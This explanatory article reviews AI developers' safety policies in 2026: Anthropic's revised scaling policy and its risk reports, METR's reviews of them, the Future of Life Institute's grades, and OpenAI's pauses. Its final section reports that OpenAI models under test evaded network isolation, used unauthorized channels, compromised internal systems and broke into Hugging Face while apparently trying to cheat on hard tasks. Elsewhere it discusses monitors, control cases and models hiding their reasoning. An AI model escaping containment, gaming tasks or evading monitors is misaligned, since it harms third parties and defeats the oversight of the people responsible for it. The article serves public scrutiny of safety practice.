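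The rules around the promise loosened, though. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 1.0 required Anthropic to test its models every three months, with tests that gave warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from a dangerous threshold. When Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024, it admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months because the short deadlines had led to rushed testing.

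Anthropic also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It had concluded that this ability didn't require them at the levels it first considered. If that was right, the original rule would have required a lot of effort for little gain in safety.

Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level meant for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic no longer had to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft hardly changed the risk. About a week later, it put the ASL-3 protections into effect for the first time.

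| Version | When Anthropic must pause or delay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | It can't put the next level's safeguards in place in time | Anthropic, using tests its board approved in advance |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The same, but with more flexible tests and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | It has a model that could transform AI research, and either a clear lead or competitors that are all demonstrably careful | The same two people, with board approval in some cases |

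### What still triggers a delay

In version 3, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that a developer whose models could automate AI research make a strong argument that nobody inside the company, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

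The remaining duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors, which was already in the contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). They apply only to a "highly capable" model and only in two situations:

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
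- *Every competitor is careful.* If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, and this is also when it would lose the most by pausing. The second condition gets harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If each of four competitors independently has a 70 percent chance of having a strong safety argument, the chance that all four have one is 24 percent. Anthropic would also need to know that they all do, and it admits that it will often lack the information.

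A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to increase further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more compute and better algorithms, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

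In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to the overall pace of progress. If AI doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at the old rate and the model wouldn't cross the threshold. This is a reasonable choice because Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but it means models could do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

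People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed such a line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer base an important part of their case for going ahead on the claim that competitors already create similar risks, they need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic must then publish its comparison with those competitors and describe what it has done to press for regulation.

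### Anthropic's reasons and the critics

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported, it also cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

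The strength of this argument depends on how competitors respond to a pause. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, for a total of 10. If one stops and the other four add 1.5 points by taking over its customers and staff, the total falls only to 9.5, and the company that stopped has lost its business. If all five stopped, the total would fall to zero. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, which in this example would require the others to add more than 2 points. That could happen if the company that stopped was doing most of the useful safety research, but Anthropic doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

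Any of the five companies could also use the same argument to justify continuing, and each would be partly right. Each company that continues then becomes one of the reckless competitors that the others can cite as a reason to continue.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. They saw little reason for others to try if the company most associated with pause commitments couldn't keep one.

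In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic. One was that its new policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change in his reply as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. He also listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions aggressively.

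These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But the objection to the new policy still stands, because outsiders used to know in advance when the company was supposed to stop and now mostly have to trust its judgement at the time. In April 2026 Anthropic stated more clearly that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but any company can pause without a policy.

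### Cheap promises and expensive pauses

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that don't exist when a company writes its rules but could emerge quickly. This is a sensible reason to make a promise early. It also means that the company makes the promise before keeping it requires much sacrifice.

Suppose a young company expects $100 million in revenue over six months and sees a 2 percent chance of having to pause for that long. The promise has an expected cost of $2 million, and the company gets the goodwill immediately. Three years later, it expects $10 billion over six months and puts the chance of a pause at 30 percent. The expected cost is now $3 billion, or 1,500 times as much, and leaving the promise in place would earn little new goodwill.

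Anthropic was approaching one of its policy's thresholds when it changed the policy. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult." Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy. A comprehensive rewrite must have taken longer than that, so the announcement probably didn't cause it, but both came when the old rules were about to become much harder to satisfy.

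Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so changing it arguably broke no rule. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. A pause commitment that the company can rewrite at such short notice is a fairly weak constraint. A longer notice period, or a rule that changes don't apply to models already in training, would have made the promise harder to drop when it mattered.

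### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other large developers, including OpenAI in its 2025 framework, had already made their rules depend on what competitors did. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework, from the same month, called for halting development only if a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could remove Meta's reason to stop.

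OpenAI's rule is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical misuse whatever others do, but it makes no such guarantee about the overall safety of a highly capable model if a competitor is careless.

### Risk reports and outside review

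Anthropic added two kinds of publication in version 3. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress openly. By April 2026 it had met two of them, including one to launch ambitious security research projects.

The other is a Risk Report every three to six months. For each main threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The reports cover publicly released models, as well as models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted version, which gives staff a chance to object if the public version is misleading.

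Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for one. It must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, and they can't have a financial interest in the company.

Outsiders have reviewed more than the policy requires. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found the risk from misalignment in the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible," and Anthropic published a review by METR alongside it. In early 2026, METR also ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

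In May 2026, METR criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of how employees used the models (METR, 2026). METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

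The second report, published in August 2026, runs to 186 pages. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarizes the main changes. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." It kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

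Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including that unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also let training scores influence its models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning.

### METR's review of the misalignment section

In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably catch most attempts at harm. It acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, or might recognise tests more often and behave better in them.

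Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process.

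Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, which would remove that protection. A new model could therefore be much more dangerous than the old one, even with the same flaws and the same monitoring.

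Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reassuring risk rating is weak evidence if the company's methods would probably produce it whether the risk is high or low. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods produce a rating of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the chance that the risk is high only from 20 percent to about 16 percent.

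On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team more access, similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can still require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls within them.

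*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few people for the job. METR's public criticisms are some evidence against the concern about its independence, although it has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in each of its 2026 reviews of the Risk Reports. Gyges's objection about METR's authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

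### Reports compared with a rule to stop

The risk reports have given the public much more information than the old pause commitment, which revealed little about whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic's classifiers had a gap for eleven months, and outsiders learned of it because the company had to write a detailed report. METR's reviews then gave readers good reasons to discount some of Anthropic's reassurances.

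The reports do much less to make the company stop. METR found that the evidence wasn't enough to confidently rule out misalignment, but the policy didn't require Anthropic to delay a model as a result. Under the old rule, Anthropic was supposed to pause if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate, though it would have judged that for itself.

A fixed rule also has drawbacks. Anthropic's early trigger for self-copying models was probably too cautious, and the company has had to revise its current threshold for automated research several times in a few months. A company can also hold back without a rule, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did when it paused some training in August 2026. But the company can end such a pause whenever it likes, and competitors can't count on it when deciding whether to slow down themselves.

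A company could combine the two by attaching a consequence to the review. For example, if an outside reviewer found the evidence inadequate, the company could not deploy a more capable model internally until it supplied better evidence or the reviewer changed its mind. The company would then not have to define a dangerous capability years in advance. Because the reviewer would have real power, the company couldn't be the one to choose or dismiss it. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

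## Company plans for superhuman AI and their grades

Anthropic's risk reports cover models it has already built. Anthropic and several competitors also want to build AI that is more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and they will need a way to keep it under control. Seven outside experts examined nine developers' preparations for this as part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026). They found no credible plan at any of the leading companies, and the highest grade for these preparations was a D+.

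### What a usable plan would contain

Nobody knows yet how to control a system much more capable than people, so a plan can't be a finished solution. It can still contain five things:

1. the problem the company expects
2. dated milestones that would show whether the research is on track
3. the staff, compute and money set aside for it
4. a named person who is responsible for the plan and can hold up a new model
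5. what the company will do if the research fails

Suppose a company expects that future models may hide their aims during tests. It gives a named director 200 researchers and a tenth of its research compute. By the end of 2027, the team must find the hidden goal in at least 95 of 100 models that colleagues have trained to have one. If the team finds only 60, the company won't train a more capable model until the methods improve. All of these numbers might be wrong, but outsiders could tell whether the company was following its plan.

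The Future of Life Institute also looked for strong cyber-defences in place before dangerous systems arrive, a way to stop insiders from using superintelligent AI to seize power, and a way to share the benefits if AI replaces most workers. It looked for a numerical limit on the risk of losing control as well, and found none at the nine companies.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The institute found no explicit strategy at these three companies for keeping such AI under control, but each has published parts of one.

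Google DeepMind's safety team set out its research agenda in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). The paper covers AI at about the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults, and concentrates on deliberate misuse and on models that pursue aims of their own. To address the second risk, the team proposes making the model behave well and putting security measures around it to limit the damage if it doesn't.

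Before using a model, the company would need a safety case arguing either that the model can't do the harmful thing (an inability case) or that it could but the company would catch it (a control case). Inability cases stop working as models improve, and so would METR's main reason for rating the risk from Anthropic's models as low. For superhuman AI, a company would have to rely almost entirely on control, although the model might be better at hiding its actions than the monitors are at finding them.

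OpenAI sets out its plans mainly in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect a single moment when AI became transformative, and now expects continuous progress. The document lists five principles, including embracing uncertainty, human control and using several layers of protection. OpenAI has long favoured releasing steadily more powerful systems in order to learn from each one. This approach works well for mistakes that are visible and reversible, but it is much less reassuring for a system that could escape control, because the company might not get a chance to use what it learned.

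Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes three possible futures, in which alignment turns out to be easy, moderately hard or close to impossible, and lists six lines of research, such as studying how models work inside. In 2025 Amodei set a goal of having tools by 2027 that can "reliably detect most model problems." Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, proposed using many overlapping checks, so that one catches what another misses.

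Overlapping checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss 20 percent of dangerous models would together miss only 0.8 percent. But if all three fail whenever a model detects a test, they could still miss 20 percent.

The table compares the three companies on the five parts of a plan. It draws mostly on the institute's summaries of their documents.

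| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected problem | Misuse, and models with aims of their own | Dangers that grow gradually with each model | Depends on how hard alignment proves to be |
| Milestones | Capability thresholds without dates | Capability thresholds without dates | Tools to detect most problems by 2027 |
| Resources | No total; $5–15 million a year for outside researchers | No total; $7.5 million for an outside research fund | No total; about 6 percent of research compute in one reported week |
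| Responsible person | Unclear who can stop a release | Heads of safety and alignment research; leadership decides on releases | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive |
| If research fails | No promise to pause since version 3.0 of its framework | Stop developing a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards | Delay only under conditions that depend on competitors |

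OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its Superalignment team included every part of a plan except a fallback, which is more than any plan in the table. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, which suggests that a fairly good plan on paper does little to guarantee that a company will carry it out.

The institute also asked companies whether they had a plan to keep human-level and superhuman AI "controllable, safe and beneficial." OpenAI said it had a public plan and cited its mission, its safety principles, its alignment research blog and the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge. It didn't connect any of this work to a decision about when to hold back a more capable model. Anthropic said it had an internal plan and linked to its compliance framework, which sorts models into two tiers by how well they can act alone and deceive people. In its safety policy, Anthropic says it expects AI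 systems to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and it acknowledges that capable models could deceive people and obscure the evidence.

### Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Meta told the institute that its public safety framework was its plan. The April 2026 version covers two scenarios in which people lose control of a model. It also lists broader concerns, such as models that copy themselves and staff who lose the skills to oversee them, but makes no binding commitment to test for these or prevent them. Meta intends its models to accept shutdown and to avoid seeking power by coercion, and it promises to publish tests of whether they behave as intended.

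xAI has thresholds for some severe risks and says it would fully shut down a system in an emergency, but the institute found no strategy for superhuman AI. It found none at Mistral either, and noted that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks.

The institute found no public strategy at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, though Z.ai reported having an internal one. All three have signed a Chinese industry commitment on AI safety. Reviewers described leaving the matter to government guidance as "complete passivity". Chinese companies work under more binding AI rules than most of their American competitors, and a 2025 Chinese government framework calls for strictly preventing loss of control. But the institute found no binding rule or technical standard in China that puts this aim into practice.

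### Safety teams and emergency procedures

The survey asked each company to list its technical safety teams and estimate their number of full-time technical staff. Only Z.ai gave a number, saying that more than ten people work on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI named two leaders and eight teams or projects, Anthropic named four teams and said there were more, and Meta named two. The published results show no answer from Google DeepMind.

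The institute counted the papers and other substantial releases relevant to extreme risks that nine companies published from 2023 to May 2026. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba Cloud 4, and the other four companies had none. The count is a rough measure of the scale of each company's safety work, because it leaves out unpublished work and treats a minor paper the same as a major one. It also doesn't measure what share of a company's research effort goes to safety.

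Lists of teams go out of date quickly too. OpenAI's answer included its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. By 20 August 2026, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post from the campaign group ControlAI.

Companies seem better prepared for faults in their current products. OpenAI can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide, and did so in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai reported that it has a tested way to do the same, ran at least one live emergency drill in the past year and keeps staff on duty around the clock. These measures help when the fault is in the newest release and the company still controls the model.

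They are less useful for dangers that start inside the company. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, but it told the institute that many of its own teams were using its latest model before outside testers had finished their work on it. OpenAI also has no written rule requiring it to tell an outside authority if a model exceeds the level of risk it considers unacceptable. Google DeepMind aims to tell governments in such a case, and Z.ai reported that its policy requires it to tell a regulator.

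### How the reviewers graded the companies

The reviewers used evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, which the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer gave companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
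|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
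| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The existential safety domain covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds people. Its four indicators are the company's strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Their D grades therefore partly reflect research and are a weaker measure of the quality of their plans.

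Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate." Reviewers welcomed Meta's new interest in the subject but still gave the company an F.

One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, because "detection is not prevention." That is true, but a company that detects a dangerous model can refuse to use it, so interpretability is much more useful if the company has committed in advance to acting on what it finds. That commitment is the weakest part of the three leaders' plans.

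The institute seems to round down when it turns averages into letters. OpenAI's 2.28 became a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, although its grade is C+ in one passage of the text. Any average below 0.7 becomes an F. If two reviewers give a company a D and two give it an F, its average is 0.5 and it gets an F. The six companies with an F in existential safety may therefore not be equally unprepared.

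### Changes since 2024

The table shows each company's overall score and existential safety grade in all four editions. The earlier figures are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13, D+ | 2.64, D | 2.67, D | 2.66, D+ |
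| OpenAI | 1.32, D- | 2.10, F | 2.31, D | 2.28, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55, D | 1.76, D- | 2.08, D | 2.01, D |
| Meta | 0.65, F | 1.06, F | 1.10, F | 1.32, F |
| xAI | 0.75, F | 1.23, F | 1.17, F | 0.65, F |
| Z.ai | 1.11, F | 0.62, F | 1.12, F | 0.88, F |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37, F | 1.02, F | 0.47, F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98, F | 0.87, F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33, F |

The three leaders' overall scores rose until December 2025 and have since slipped slightly. In existential safety, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same grades as in 2024, although their models have become far more capable. OpenAI's grade in that category fell from a D- to an F, then rose to a D+.

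Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions, but its score fell by only 0.03. If one of five reviewers lowers a company's grade in one domain by a full letter, the company's overall score falls by about that much. The panel and the indicators also changed between editions. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, and both those changes and the company's conduct probably contributed.

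### Weaknesses of the index

Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. Suppose a reviewer gives a company an F for strategy, a D for internal monitoring, a B for research and a C for supporting outsiders. With equal weights, these average 1.5, a D+. If strategy counts for half, the average is 1.0, a D. If it counts for 80 percent, the average is 0.4, an F. Two reviewers could agree on every fact and still give quite different grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

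The evidence was also uneven, because only five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Those companies could describe good work they hadn't published, and responding to the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Survey participation doesn't fully explain the scores, since Alibaba Cloud didn't respond and scored almost the same as Z.ai. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one. It also got an F for current harms after reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children, which justifies a low grade more than not answering the survey does. The institute could not verify individual companies' claims.

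Another concern is that the institute campaigns on this subject. When world leaders called for restraint at the United Nations in September 2026, Aguirre welcomed their calls on the institute's behalf in *Statement* (2026) but wanted "practical solutions." Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could oppose a ban and still have an excellent plan. But the indicator is one of ten in the information-sharing domain, so with equal weights it would make up less than 2 percent of the overall score.

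The panel's views probably affect how strict the grades are more than how the companies rank. Someone who thinks a loss of control is very unlikely might give Anthropic a B on the same evidence. They can still check whether a company has published milestones, a budget and a fallback, regardless of how large the risk is. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments put the same three companies on top, which gives the overall ranking some outside support.

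Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, even though their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. This objection is fair for one indicator, which covers whether users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. But the institute also counted open weights in Mistral's favour, as a form of access for outside researchers. The objection also doesn't explain why Mistral has no published strategy or safety framework.

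### Whether detailed plans are premature

Z.ai gave the most direct defence of not publishing a plan, telling the Future of Life Institute that the field is developing rapidly and that "there are still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions." OpenAI's emphasis on uncertainty and on learning from each release suggests similar reasoning.

Recent research partly supports this argument. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It turned to more practical methods, partly because rapid progress in AI had opened up better ways to test them. A detailed plan from 2023 that depended on reverse-engineering would have needed a rewrite, and a company that had publicly promised results from it might have kept funding it for too long.

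But as with safety frameworks, immature science is a much weaker reason to leave staff, leaders and review dates out of a plan. Drug companies don't know whether a drug will work, but they budget for the trial and decide beforehand which results would stop it.

Uncertainty also makes a fallback plan more important. When the field is changing as fast as Z.ai describes, alignment research could easily fall behind the models, and the company would then have to choose between waiting and going ahead without a solution.

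In July 2025, after one reviewer wrote that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan," the Future of Life Institute asked each company to publish a first one, "however imperfect." Larsen, Dean and colleagues, who are outside the companies, have since written a much more detailed plan. *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public, with supplements on verification, security and alignment research. Much of the plan depends on governments, so no company could carry it out alone. Many of its assumptions may be wrong, but other people can find and dispute them.

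Anthropic could start with Amodei's goal of detecting "most model problems," which already has a target date of 2027. It would need to define what counts as meeting that goal, publish what resources it is putting into the work, and decide what it will do with its next model if the tools aren't ready.

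## OpenAI's ignored warnings and the cost of new safeguards in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI had to decide several times whether better safeguards were worth a delay. When two employees warned that the company was poorly monitoring its newest models during testing, executives prioritized the release date. After OpenAI models broke out of a test in July and attacked another company, OpenAI paused parts of its training twice and began to use much more compute for monitoring.

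### The warnings and the answer

The warnings became public on 29 September 2026 through a *New York Times* report, which Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints in part. Months before the July attack, the two employees emailed top executives. They worried that OpenAI wasn't keeping its newest models secure or watching them properly during tests of how advanced they were. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols.

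The *Times* saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. A large company gets too many warnings to delay a product for each one, but this warning was specific, and OpenAI already had a remedy in the monitors it was running on other work.

According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. He conceded that OpenAI needed to improve faster. But independent security researchers who had found bugs that let them view employees' internal communications told the *Times* that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

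Employees said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved (凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026)). The board's safety committee could delay a release, but the employees were worried about tests before any release.

### The July incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. The models communicated through unauthorized channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

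OpenAI thinks the models were mainly trying to cheat. The test was very hard, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The models rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some took bigger and bigger risks to find an answer.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests to allow full testing of cyber risks, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. That was a decent reason, because a model that refuses to attack anything will look harmless, even though somebody might later remove the refusals. But a company that removes some protections needs to watch more closely, and OpenAI watched these tests less. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests.

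An internal team noticed some of the unauthorized communication and internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July, when the models had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in the spring would probably have done worse, because the company has since used what it learned from the investigation to improve its methods. Still, with this estimate OpenAI comes close to admitting that the two employees had been worried about the right thing, although the *Times* report doesn't establish that they meant these particular tests.

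Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called closely watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Experts told *Fortune* that the compute for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Monitoring the tests in the first place would have added about a fifth to their compute at the rate OpenAI now reports, so its cost would have depended on the size of the tests.

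### The August pause

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the company adjusts it to favour the attempts that scored well.

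In a separate development unrelated to Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework, in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Under the framework, OpenAI had to slow down work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, and it paused internal activities that didn't meet a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

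OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains both decisions. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra jobs were waiting for more secure systems. Safety and alignment work was due to move to those systems first. OpenAI later added that it had reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment.

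Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI paused parts of AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests it may have been the first public case of any frontier developer slowing a model because of cyber risks. Constantin reports that Anthropic said at the time it saw no need to slow down. OpenAI therefore paused without any assurance that a major competitor would do the same.

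The pause was narrower than some headlines implied, as smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. The company itself judged the safeguards good enough and began releasing Astra within days, less than five weeks after the first warning from its tests.

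### What the 20 percent pays for

In August OpenAI also described a new monitoring system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which use more compute. The larger systems examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and everything that led up to them, looking for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

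OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model uses tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July. For Astra, it also covers all other use with tools.

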